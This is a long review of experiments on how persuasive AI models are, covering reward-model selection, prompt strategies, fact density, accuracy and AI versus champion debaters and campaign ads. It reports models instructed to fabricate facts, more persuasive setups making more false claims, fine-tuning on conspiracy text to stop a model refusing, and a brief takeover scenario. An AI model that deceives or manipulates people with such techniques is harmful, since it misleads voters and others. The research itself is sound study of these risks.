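The third experiment included two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which the researchers treat as the same size with different post-training. The later version was 3.50 points more persuasive, slightly more than the 3.2 points that the line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. But the 3.50 includes conversations in which the researchers had added their own persuasion training. Between the two versions as OpenAI released them, the gap was 3.15 points, about the same as the prediction. The prediction is also shaky, because it extends the line well beyond the data, where commercial models show no reliable trend.

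Even so, OpenAI's update raised the model's persuasive effect by more than a third, from 8.6 to 11.8 points. Outsiders cannot see what the company changed, and the study contains no evidence that it was training for persuasion. A developer could therefore make a model much more persuasive while trying to improve something else.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also trained models to persuade, using two methods. The simpler one was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The researchers predicted each earlier participant's final rating from their starting rating, the issue and their personal characteristics. They kept the quarter of conversations (about 9,000) in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction, and trained models to produce similar replies.

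The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores replies by how much they are likely to change a person's mind. The team built it by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations and their outcomes. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model drafted 12 replies, or 20 in the last experiment. The reward model scored each draft based on the conversation so far, and the software sent the participant only the highest-scoring one.

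The table gives the treatment effects in percentage points for two sizes of Llama.

| Training for persuasion | 8 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Imitation | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Reward model | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

The reward model raised the small Llama's persuasive effect by about half, to roughly the level of the August 2024 GPT-4o, which moved people by 8.5 points in the same experiment. Averaged over both model sizes, the reward model added 2.32 points and imitation added 0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero.

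A little statistics shows why picking among drafts can work so well. Suppose that the drafts' true persuasiveness follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On average, the best of 12 drafts lies 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 lies 1.87 above it. The reward model can only estimate persuasiveness, so the expected gain shrinks in proportion to the correlation r between its scores and the truth:

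gain per reply ≈ 1.63 × r × σ

The gain from choosing among a model's drafts depends heavily on how much they vary (σ). If they are nearly identical, even a perfect judge adds little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest this may be why the reward model added only 0.63 points to commercial models, whose longer post-training may make their replies more uniform.

Imitation may have failed because of how the researchers chose the examples. Someone can move further than predicted because the model argued well or because that person was open to the idea, and one conversation isn't enough to tell which. Many of the 9,000 "successful" dialogues were probably ordinary arguments with receptive people. The reward model's training data was similarly noisy, but it included failures as well as successes. The reward model also only had to rank replies to the same person, so that person's openness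 did not affect the ranking.

The team warns that people with limited computing power could use this method to turn a small open model into a strong persuader. This is only partly true, because the small Llama reached 9 points with a specially trained GPT-4o judging every reply, and training that judge took tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in three stages. They first used text from conspiracy websites, because training on it stopped the model from refusing to write persuasively. They then trained the model to imitate the arguments that Anthropic had collected for its 2024 comparison of Claude models. Finally, they used preference optimization on pairs of arguments for the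 same claim, making the model more likely to produce the one that had moved readers much more.

The researchers then had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico. The texts came from the model after each training stage, from GPT-4, or from a neutral source. Neutral text shifted readers by 0.06 on the rating scale. The conspiracy-trained model shifted them by 0.10, and imitation training raised this to 0.18, a significant gain of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimization added less than 0.01.

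The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because their baselines differed. Dalmiere and colleagues compared imitation with a model that had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites and had been given few examples of a short, orderly argument. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues started with models that could already hold a conversation, so imitation had less to add. The null result for preference optimization is also weak evidence that it has no effect, because the reported averages and spreads imply an interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.06, and the upper end is about three quarters of the gain from imitation.

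This trial also deserves less weight because the researchers did not preregister it and measured reactions only to static messages. GPT-4's texts did no better than the neutral ones, even though GPT-4 matched or beat political consultants in an earlier trial, which suggests that something in the setup held it back. Still, in both studies, a small model with the right training matched or beat a much larger one.

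### Instructions and personal data

Instructions are the easiest way to change a model, since anyone with access can write them. In each conversation, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave the model one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as possible, and the others also described a strategy, usually one from research on human persuasion. The table compares each of the others with the basic prompt, in percentage points. The last column shows information density, the number of checkable factual claims the model made in a conversation. With the basic prompt, models in the last experiment made 4.3 per conversation.

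| Strategy | Effect in all experiments | Effect in the last experiment | Claims in the last experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information: offer many facts and much evidence | +2.3 | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Free choice among all the strategies | +1.4 | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Debate: use techniques from parliamentary speeches | +1.3 | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Norms: show that similar people agree | 0.0 | −0.9 | 12.0 |
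| Storytelling: share experiences and narratives | 0.0 | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing: appeal to the person's own values | −0.8 | −1.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing: draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.4 |

The information prompt had an effect of 10.6 points against 8.3 for the basic prompt, an increase of 27%. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which researchers had studied as ways to reach people whom facts alone might not move, did worse than no strategy. They may still work when people use them. Models may carry them out badly, and people may not feel heard by a machine. A model that spends its first few turns asking questions also has less time for arguments in a ten-minute chat.

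The information prompt's advantage did not hold up with newer models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared the exact prompt with a plain request to persuade in two experiments, in August and November 2025, and found no overall benefit. The prompt seemed to help Anthropic's and xAI's models slightly, but the gains were small compared with their standard errors. It clearly hurt OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1's effect, measured by the share of people who ended up on its side, fell from 17 to 13 percentage points, and GPT-5's fell from 20 to 11. The best prompt for one model may therefore work badly for another, and a result from spring 2025 may be a poor guide to later models.

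Personal data made less difference than either training or prompts. Salvi and colleagues' debates had left the size of the benefit unclear, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had a large enough sample to estimate it more precisely. In some conversations they gave the model the person's starting rating and written reasons for it. In others they also used nine further details, including age, education and party, to train the model or to guide the reward model's choices. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of about 8.5 points, and no version added a full point.

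Personalization helps only if different people respond to different arguments, and the team interprets its result as evidence that people vary little in this respect. But the comparison measures only the value of knowing about someone beforehand, since a model without a profile can still adapt once the person starts typing. No one tested what an assistant might learn from months of private conversation with one person, which could be more useful than survey answers to an AI trying to win over a particular official.

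### Why information might matter

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues propose that information density explains much of what they found. They measured it by having GPT-4o extract every checkable claim from the persuaders' messages, a total of 466,769 claims. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample of 198 messages, and their average count correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade better. The correlation across the eight prompts was 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. With the information prompt, the March 2025 GPT-4o made 28 claims per conversation and moved people by 15.4 points, compared with 9 claims and 11.8 points with the other prompts. The reward model increased both claims and persuasion in the Llama models, but had little effect on either in the commercial models.

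To see how far this pattern extended, the team estimated the average number of claims for every randomized combination of model, training, prompt and personalization, then tested how well that number alone predicted changes in opinion. It explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across the combinations, and 75% among commercial models.

These figures do not prove that the claims themselves changed people's minds. Because the researchers assigned prompts at random, they can conclude that the information prompt caused larger shifts than the basic one, but they did not randomly assign the number of claims. A prompt that asks for facts may also make a model write more, sound more expert, cite more sources and ask fewer questions, and any of these could explain the larger shifts. The correlation of 0.77 is also based on only eight prompts, and its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99.

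The number of claims cannot fully explain the differences in persuasion in the study. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added to persuasion. In the last experiment, the norms prompt produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was slightly less persuasive. With the information prompt, Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation and moved people by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 made 22 and moved them by 15.5.

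Chen, Kalla and Le had a newer model, GPT-5.2, rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten strategies. People changed their views no more in conversations with more evidence, such as named sources and numbers. Persuasion was most strongly associated with urging the person to act, for example by signing a petition. But the researchers acknowledge that the change of mind may have caused the suggestion, since a petition is a more natural suggestion for someone who is already coming round. Their ratings also measured how prominent the evidence was, which is different from counting claims.

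Other evidence favours the original explanation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in their later contests between AI and people that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so length alone is probably not the cause. They also slowed the AI to human speed, which is closer to an experiment on claims than any comparison of prompts. Information probably helps change opinions, though apparently it doesn't help get people to act.

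### The cost in accuracy

The claims were mostly true. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of each one from 0 to 100. On a sample of claims, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of the two fact-checkers. The average rating was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the team's threshold for accuracy.

But the most persuasive setups were generally less accurate. When the researchers prompted the March 2025 GPT-4o for information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%, and Grok-3's fell from 73% to 45%. That version of GPT-4o was much more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, while imitation, which did not improve persuasion, raised it by 4.9.

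False claims could be a cause of the extra persuasion or a by-product of it. A model that has to produce 25 facts in ten minutes may run out of facts it knows and start guessing, even if the guesses don't persuade anyone. To test this, the team told the largest Llama to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model under the ordinary information prompt. The instruction to fabricate did not make it more persuasive. The effect was 0.73 points smaller, with an interval from −1.74 to 0.28.

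This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model hardly followed its instructions. Its share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment compared two almost equally truthful sets of conversations and cannot show what would happen if a model lied freely and well. In Anthropic's 2024 comparison of four prompts, the one that let Claude invent facts and sources was the most persuasive.

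Once the team accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more false claims did not persuade better. In the last experiment, each accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each false claim with only about 0.01 points more. But in later data from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, which suggests that false claims helped too. Both results are correlations across conditions, so neither settles whether a persuader gains by lying.

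Finally, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated how persuasive a model would be with every advantage combined. They trained a statistical model to predict which combinations of AI model, training, prompt and personalization would work best, and used it to pick 500 conversations without using the results of those conversations. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and those who had initially disagreed by 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. The AI averaged 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, four times the overall average, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

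## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared AI models with one another, so their study cannot show whether a skilled person in the same chat window would have been as persuasive. Earlier AI systems had at best matched trained debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that an automated debating system described in *Nature* in 2021 could not match the rhetoric of professionals. *This House Debates AI* reports 100 formal debates between the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 20 experienced debaters. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who had taken part, and the model won 51.2% of the time. But the raters judged how well each side argued and did not report whether their own views had changed.

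Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues directly measured changes in people's views. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Three of their four studies were about political opinions, with about 16,000 conversations between them, and the fourth was about donations to charity.

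### The people who faced the AI

Each persuadee rated one of ten British policy proposals, such as admitting more immigrants even if this strains public services. A website then assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation. The two sides took strict turns for two to ten exchanges, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. All used the prompt that had done best in the earlier study, an instruction to offer many facts.

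The researchers tried to find strong human persuaders to compare with the AI. Their weakest group, 132 ordinary Prolific workers, served as a baseline. To find better amateurs, they ran a four-round tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations and the most persuasive advanced. They borrowed the idea from forecasting, where tournaments have identified "superforecasters" who keep beating their peers. They invited roughly the top tenth to the main study, and 87 took part.

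The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions, and the group averaged nearly nine years of competitive experience. The debaters chose ten policy proposals by voting on which they expected to argue most persuasively, and everyone else had to argue about the same ten. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 conversations with the public.

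The tournament winners, debaters and canvassers competed within their own groups for prizes of £250 to £1,000, which gave them a reason to try. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation in proportion to their persuasive effect, set so that someone as persuasive as the AI would earn £15. The debaters averaged about £8.50 a conversation.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Human effect against control | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
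| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 practice conversations in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, about 8 paid hours of research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 points | 4.6 points (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 19 canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 points | 5.9 points (4.3 to 7.5) |

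The AI moved opinion by about 13 points whichever group it faced. Skill helped the humans, since the debaters were 3.6 points more persuasive than the laypeople, but the AI's lead over the debaters was larger than that. It is harder to tell why the tournament winners were more persuasive than ordinary laypeople, because their talent, practice and better pay could each explain the difference.

The difference was also large among people who initially opposed the proposal. After talking with an AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group. These raw shares include some people who would have crossed the midpoint after any conversation. That should not affect the gap between AI and humans of 16.5 percentage points (interval 12.9 to 20.1), because such people would appear on both sides.

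The team checked whether the average hid areas where humans did better. The AI led on all ten proposals, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. It also led significantly in 45 of 49 subgroups of persuadees, which the team had defined in advance by demographic, political and psychological traits. Its lead was 8.7 points among people whose starting rating was fairly low and 3.7 among those whose rating was fairly high, who had less room to move. The lead was also larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4).

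No individual's estimated persuasiveness reached the AI's average either. In the first two studies, the team produced 318 estimates for 275 people, because 43 debaters took part twice. The highest was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI. But each person held only a handful of conversations (about 18 for a typical debater), so the scores were noisy, and the statistical method pulls noisy scores towards the average of the person's group. The top score was barely above its group's average of 9.7, so the method could have hidden a modestly exceptional persuader. When the team repeated the analysis without this adjustment, three of the 318 scores were significantly above the AI's at the 5% level. Chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been as persuasive as the AI.

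### Coaching the debaters

Board-game players have improved by studying programs that beat the best humans, and the team wondered whether persuaders could do the same. In the second study, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI, read its instructions, and reread their own conversations, seeing for the first time how far each one had shifted the persuadee. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

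The debaters then argued about the same issues for the same prizes. Their messages were 19% longer than before, and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), which was not significant. Their effect of 9.7 points against the control was the largest of any human group in the study, but the AI's was 4.1 points larger (2.5 to 5.7). Coaching may not explain all of the debaters' gain, because they also had more practice by then and no uncoached debaters returned for comparison.

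After eight hours of coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims. That was only 1.6 extra claims, which implies that they went from about three per conversation to about four and a half, while the AI made about 37. They had started to argue more like the AI, but typing speed limited how close they could get to its output. Months of training might produce larger gains, but people would still type far more slowly than 300 words a second.

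### Slowing the AI down

In the first study, a debater's typical reply was 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began to appear in under a second. To test whether these differences mattered, the second study included a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed.

The software delayed each reply by a randomly varying time that averaged about 92 seconds. Length was harder to control, because the models followed an instruction to write about 51 words only loosely, and some kept overshooting while others undershot. The team corrected for this by giving each model a new target every day:

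new target = (51 − p × average length so far) ÷ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of planned conversations the model has already finished. If it has finished 40% of them with an average of 60 words per message, the new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words. Meeting that target for the rest of the study would bring its overall average to 51. Individual messages could still be longer or shorter than a debater's.

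With these limits the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one (interval 2.8 to 5.5). People averaged 6.4 exchanges with the slowed AI and 6.5 with the unrestricted one, so they did not cut their conversations short out of impatience.

Because the software assigned persuadees at random to the fast or slow AI, the restriction must have caused the drop. This counts against the idea that the models had found a psychological technique that champion debaters lack, since such a technique should have helped in short messages too. It also shows that the AI's lead depends on the medium. An AI has a large advantage when it can send a page of text at once to someone willing to read it, and may have little or none otherwise.

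The experiment does not show which part of the restriction mattered, because length and speed changed together. Short messages leave less room for facts, while a delay might make the persuader seem hesitant or let the persuadee's attention wander. Two more groups, one with long, slow messages and one with short, fast ones, would have separated these effects.

Persuadees also rated the slowed version 7.5 points higher for human-likeness, which may matter because people treat an AI opponent differently. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of taste, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner that argued against them. A language model wrote all the partner's replies, but some participants believed they were talking with a person. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and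 changed their views more. Many saw AI as having a fixed position or no real opinion, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind.

If the slowed AI passed for a person more often, its persuadees may have argued back more, and some of the lost 4.2 points would then not be due to the reduced information. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did not ask persuadees to guess whether their partner was an AI, because most took part several times and the question could have affected their later conversations. There is reason to doubt that any such effect was large, because people care much less about exercise times than about immigration, and the team cites research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

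### Facts and what comes with them

The team thinks AI persuades better because it delivers more information per conversation. One piece of evidence is that slowing the AI lowered people's ratings of it as a source of information more than their ratings of its rapport with them. Ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much people had learned from it each fell by about 11.8 points, while ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was to talk to fell by 6.8 and 6.4 points.

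Another piece of evidence is the number of checkable claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation for the unrestricted AI to about 12 for the slowed one. Across the human and AI groups in the first two studies, a group's average number of claims closely predicted its average change in opinion. The R² was 0.89, meaning that a line through the averages accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups. The team plotted claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 to 10 claims counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The fit was about as good for humans alone (0.89) and for AI alone (0.90).

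These figures are less decisive than they look. Averages vary much less than individual conversations do, and the first two studies had only four groups of human persuaders, so the human line passes through very few points. The groups also differed in other ways that correlate with making more claims. Champion debaters know more facts than random Prolific users, but they probably also write more clearly and spot weak objections faster.

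The team then analysed individual conversations and found that whether the persuader was an AI made little difference once they accounted for the number of claims. Leaving out the slowed AI, human persuaders were an estimated 0.9 points less persuasive than AI at the same number of claims (interval −3.0 to 1.1). With the slowed AI included, humans were an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive, and the interval barely included zero (−0.1 to 3.0). The number of claims can therefore statistically account for most of the AI's lead. As in the earlier study, though, the researchers did not randomize the number of claims, so this does not prove that the claims caused the lead.

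A comparison within the second study suggests that persuasiveness depends on more than the number of claims. The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters seem to have made only four or five, yet the two were equally persuasive. The debaters' claims must have been more persuasive on average, or the debaters must have persuaded people in some other way. They might have chosen facts that better answered the person's objection, or the AI might have packed so many claims into 51 words that none of them had much effect.

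The results also don't explain why more claims persuade more. Each fact might give people another reason to change their minds, in which case someone who learned 37 relevant facts would be right to move further than someone who learned four. Or people might take a long list of facts as a sign of expertise and give way without examining any of them. Both explanations predict that more claims will persuade more, but they have very different implications for how easily a dishonest AI could mislead people.

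The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), sees persuasion through facts as good news about human reasonableness. That depends partly on whether the facts are true. Some of the models that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

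### Whom and what the studies left out

The humans in these studies were good at argument or at street fundraising. The team recruited no experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and points out that they might do better. The canvassers are the closest to everyday professional persuaders, but they usually talk to people about charities, whereas the study had them type arguments for policies that the debaters had picked.

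The chat rules may also have held the humans back by barring them from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply. Outside the study, a campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could send long, factual messages almost as quickly as an AI. Since the AI's lead depended on volume and speed, prepared text might have closed some of the gap, but the coaching experiment did not allow for it.

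Speech would reduce the AI's speed advantage. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking, whereas people commonly speak at around 150. The AI would need about two minutes to speak each of its 294-word replies, which it could deliver instantly in text. Face-to-face persuaders can also draw on rapport and reputation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave open how much speaking would help humans, but they cite two reasons not to expect too much. Political messages are only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and skilled, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

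The people being persuaded did not know their persuaders and had signed up for paid conversations. People who would never volunteer for a political discussion may react differently. The team warns that an advantage over strangers may not carry over to persuaders whom the audience already trusts. In a takeover scenario, trust could work for or against the AI. An engineer might trust a colleague over an unfamiliar chatbot, but might also trust an AI system they had worked with every day for a year.

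Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an assessment for the research group Forethought, accepts that AI robustly beat the experts but calls the setting narrow and contrived. Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention, inventing ideologies and deceiving people. By that definition, Linch puts current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional, and well below people like Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation. Linch bases this rough judgment more on how little visible effect AI persuasion has had in the world than on experiments. It is compatible with the results of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, since typing arguments to a willing reader for 14 minutes is only one of the skills Linch's definition covers.

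The choice of models and instructions could also have reduced the AI's lead. Every model received the prompt to offer many facts, although Chen, Kalla and Le had found that this prompt made OpenAI's GPT-5 much less persuasive than a plain request did. If GPT-5.4 reacted the same way, the prompt lowered the AI average. All the models in the study, including Claude Opus 4.6, which was consistently the most persuasive, are older than the best public models of December 2026. Newer models may well do better, though in the earlier study larger commercial models were not reliably more persuasive.

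## Conversations with voters compared with campaign advertising

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI persuasion on policy proposals. Choices between candidates are harder to influence, because many voters settled on a party long ago and campaigns already compete for the rest. An AI seeking broad public support would face the same difficulty. Researchers who study AI and elections have mostly compared AI with campaign advertisements rather than with human campaigners.

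### Three elections and a ballot measure

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments conducted before the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian and 2025 Polish elections. In the American experiment, 2,306 citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Software then randomly matched each of them with a language model that argued for one of the two. They exchanged three rounds of messages over about six minutes. The model had instructions to stay respectful and factual and to acknowledge the person's views. According to a Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

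*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that in the United States, a conversation raised support for the AI's candidate by an average of 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the movement came from opponents. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after talking with a model that supported her, while people who already favoured the AI's candidate moved only slightly. Voting intentions also shifted by a few points. In Canada and Poland, opponents moved about 10 points. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that opinions on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs moved by roughly 10 to 14 points in a smaller experiment with about 500 people in Massachusetts.

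The effects seem larger where opinions are less settled. By 2024 almost every American had a view of Trump, while many people in Massachusetts had probably never thought much about psychedelics. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments also differed in their dates, models and participants.

A shift of a few points wins few votes if opponents start far from the midpoint. One of the article's referees objected that someone who goes from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and asked the team to analyse the people who crossed 50.

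### Facts and errors

Lin and colleagues looked for 27 rhetorical strategies in the conversations to find out how the models persuaded people. Supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success, while explicit calls to vote were rarer and less persuasive. Because these are correlations, the team also ran a version of the experiment that barred the model from using facts. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that this made the model much less persuasive.

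Chen, Kalla and Le, who found no overall benefit from telling models to offer more facts, object that the ban on facts may have made the model worse in other ways. A model that cannot mention facts struggles to answer simple questions about a candidate's record and may sound evasive. The ban therefore shows that a model needs facts to persuade well, but the drop in persuasion may overstate how much the facts themselves changed minds.

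Both findings could be true, because the experiments varied the number of facts over different ranges. The ban took a model from some facts to none, while the information prompt took models from some to many. In the contests between AI and experts, each extra claim seemed to add less than the one before. If that pattern holds for voters, the first few facts matter most, and a model that already uses several gains little from adding more.

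Lin and colleagues also checked thousands of the models' statements. Most were accurate, but in all three countries the models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stay factual. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know". Models learn from public text, so they may repeat errors that are more common in the writing of one side's supporters.

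The gap also depends on what counts as a factual claim. A referee asked whether the statement that Trump managed the Covid pandemic well is a checkable claim or a subjective argument. Treating more such statements as opinion might have widened or narrowed the gap. There is little sign that the errors helped the models persuade. According to another referee's summary, accuracy did not correlate with success, and David Rand, a senior member of the team, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth.

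### What the referees doubted

*Nature* published the referees' reports under the draft's title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. The first referee doubted that the results would carry over to a real campaign, because people willing to talk with a chatbot for several minutes may be unusually open to new arguments, and real voters are more distracted and cynical. The third referee was concerned that people who stay to the end of a conversation may be more receptive to AI than those who quit.

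The first referee also noted that the team had measured several outcomes without predicting which way they would move. This raises the chance of a false positive, so the referee asked for a statistical correction. The referee also criticized the draft for observing persuasive strategies without randomly assigning them, for not measuring real behaviour such as turnout or donations, and for covering only the United States.

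The published article answers some of these objections. The draft the referees described covered only the American experiments, while the final version adds Canada and Poland. It also reports the test without facts, which manipulates a strategy directly. The team used 12 models across the elections, which partly answers the referee's complaint that the draft relied on too few. The objection about willing participants still stands. Vargiu and Nai point out that voters outside an experiment can avoid a persuasive AI and hear many competing messages.

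The second referee recommended publication but thought the draft's warnings about democracy were too strong for its evidence. The referee said the chatbots had been polite and fairly accurate, which compared well with cable news, social media, or friends and relatives.

Lin and colleagues concluded that conversations with AI had larger effects than typical video advertisements, using figures for advertisements from earlier research. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. But their estimate is the share of voters who change their choice, while the 2 to 3 points for AI are steps on a rating scale. A fair comparison would test both on the same kind of people, with the same question, in the same experiment.

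### Chatbots against campaign videos

Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with a video in December 2024, in an experiment with 5,198 people. Some participants watched an unrelated video, some watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported lower college tuition for undocumented immigrants, and the rest talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The teacher's video raised support by 0.349 points on a five-point scale and the chatbot raised it by 0.363, a difference that chance could easily explain. Whether the chatbot claimed to be human or admitted to being an AI made no difference to the result.

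Campaign advertisements are much shorter than three minutes, so the team ran a second experiment with 5,267 people, using real advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The topics were immigration, transgender people's use of toilets, and the minimum wage. The advertisements and the chatbot won over almost exactly the same share of people. On the five-point scale, the advertisements did slightly better, by 0.059 points, or about 1.5 points out of 100.

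In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le compared four newer models with an advertisement of the same length. On immigration, the models raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for the advertisement. The minimum-wage advertisement failed to load, so the team borrowed an estimate of 9.7 points from the 2025 study. Giving more weight to the earlier participants who most resembled the new ones lowered that estimate to 5.9. The models moved support on the minimum wage by 13.6 points, so their lead was 7.7 points with the adjustment and 3.9 without it. The immigration result is more reliable because it used no borrowed data.

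The study had 19,145 participants and tested seven models across two experiments. The second, in November, used newer versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT but the same Grok 4 as the first. The table gives effects in percentage points relative to a control group.

| Persuader | Immigration, August | Minimum wage, August | Both issues, November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Claude | 22.4 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
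| Google's Gemini | 20.9 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| OpenAI's GPT | 19.0 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
| xAI's Grok | 18.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| Campaign advertisement | 13.5 | 5.9 (borrowed) | not tested |

Claude was the most persuasive in every column, and Grok was the least persuasive in two of the three. But each figure averages results from a plain prompt and a prompt to offer many facts. The second prompt made GPT-5 less persuasive and Claude slightly more persuasive. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each moved people by about 20 points with their better prompt.

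In November the software always had the AI argue against the participant's existing view. All four models did better when they argued for the immigration policy and the higher minimum wage than when they argued against them. Claude's effects were 26.2 and 11.8 points. Different people heard each side, and opponents of these policies on Prolific may be easier to move than supporters, so this does not show that AI is better at arguing for left-wing positions.

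Chen, Kalla and Le attribute AI's new lead over advertisements to better models. They may be right, but the prompts and the length of the chatbots' answers also changed. The 2025 prompts told Claude to listen, build rapport and show compassion, an approach close to the deep-canvassing prompt that did worst in the study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. The 2026 study dropped these instructions. Chatbots also wrote much more, a median of 614 words per conversation in August 2025 compared with 258 to 281 in the earlier experiments. The experiment did not test an older model under the new conditions, so it cannot separate the effect of better models from that of better prompts and longer answers.

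### The price of a persuaded voter

A campaign also has to pay to get people's attention, so Chen and colleagues estimated what it would cost to gain one supporter by each method:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ chance of persuading that person

In the team's first experiment, both the video and the chatbot still had an effect of about 5 percentage points after five weeks. The team assumed that a chatbot would be as persuasive in real life as in the experiment, but that an advertisement would keep only 1% of its effect, or 0.05 percentage points. Campaign practitioners estimate that showing an advertisement on YouTube costs $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents per view. That works out to $100 per persuaded voter ($0.05 / 0.0005).

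To estimate the chatbot's cost, the team spent $199.74 on ads from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to chat with the bot. This produced 55 conversations. Adding 5 cents each for running the model gives $3.68 per conversation, and dividing by 0.05 gives about $74 per voter. In a second round, the team offered people $1 to chat and paid $264.35 for 102 conversations.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
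| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid volunteers from Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
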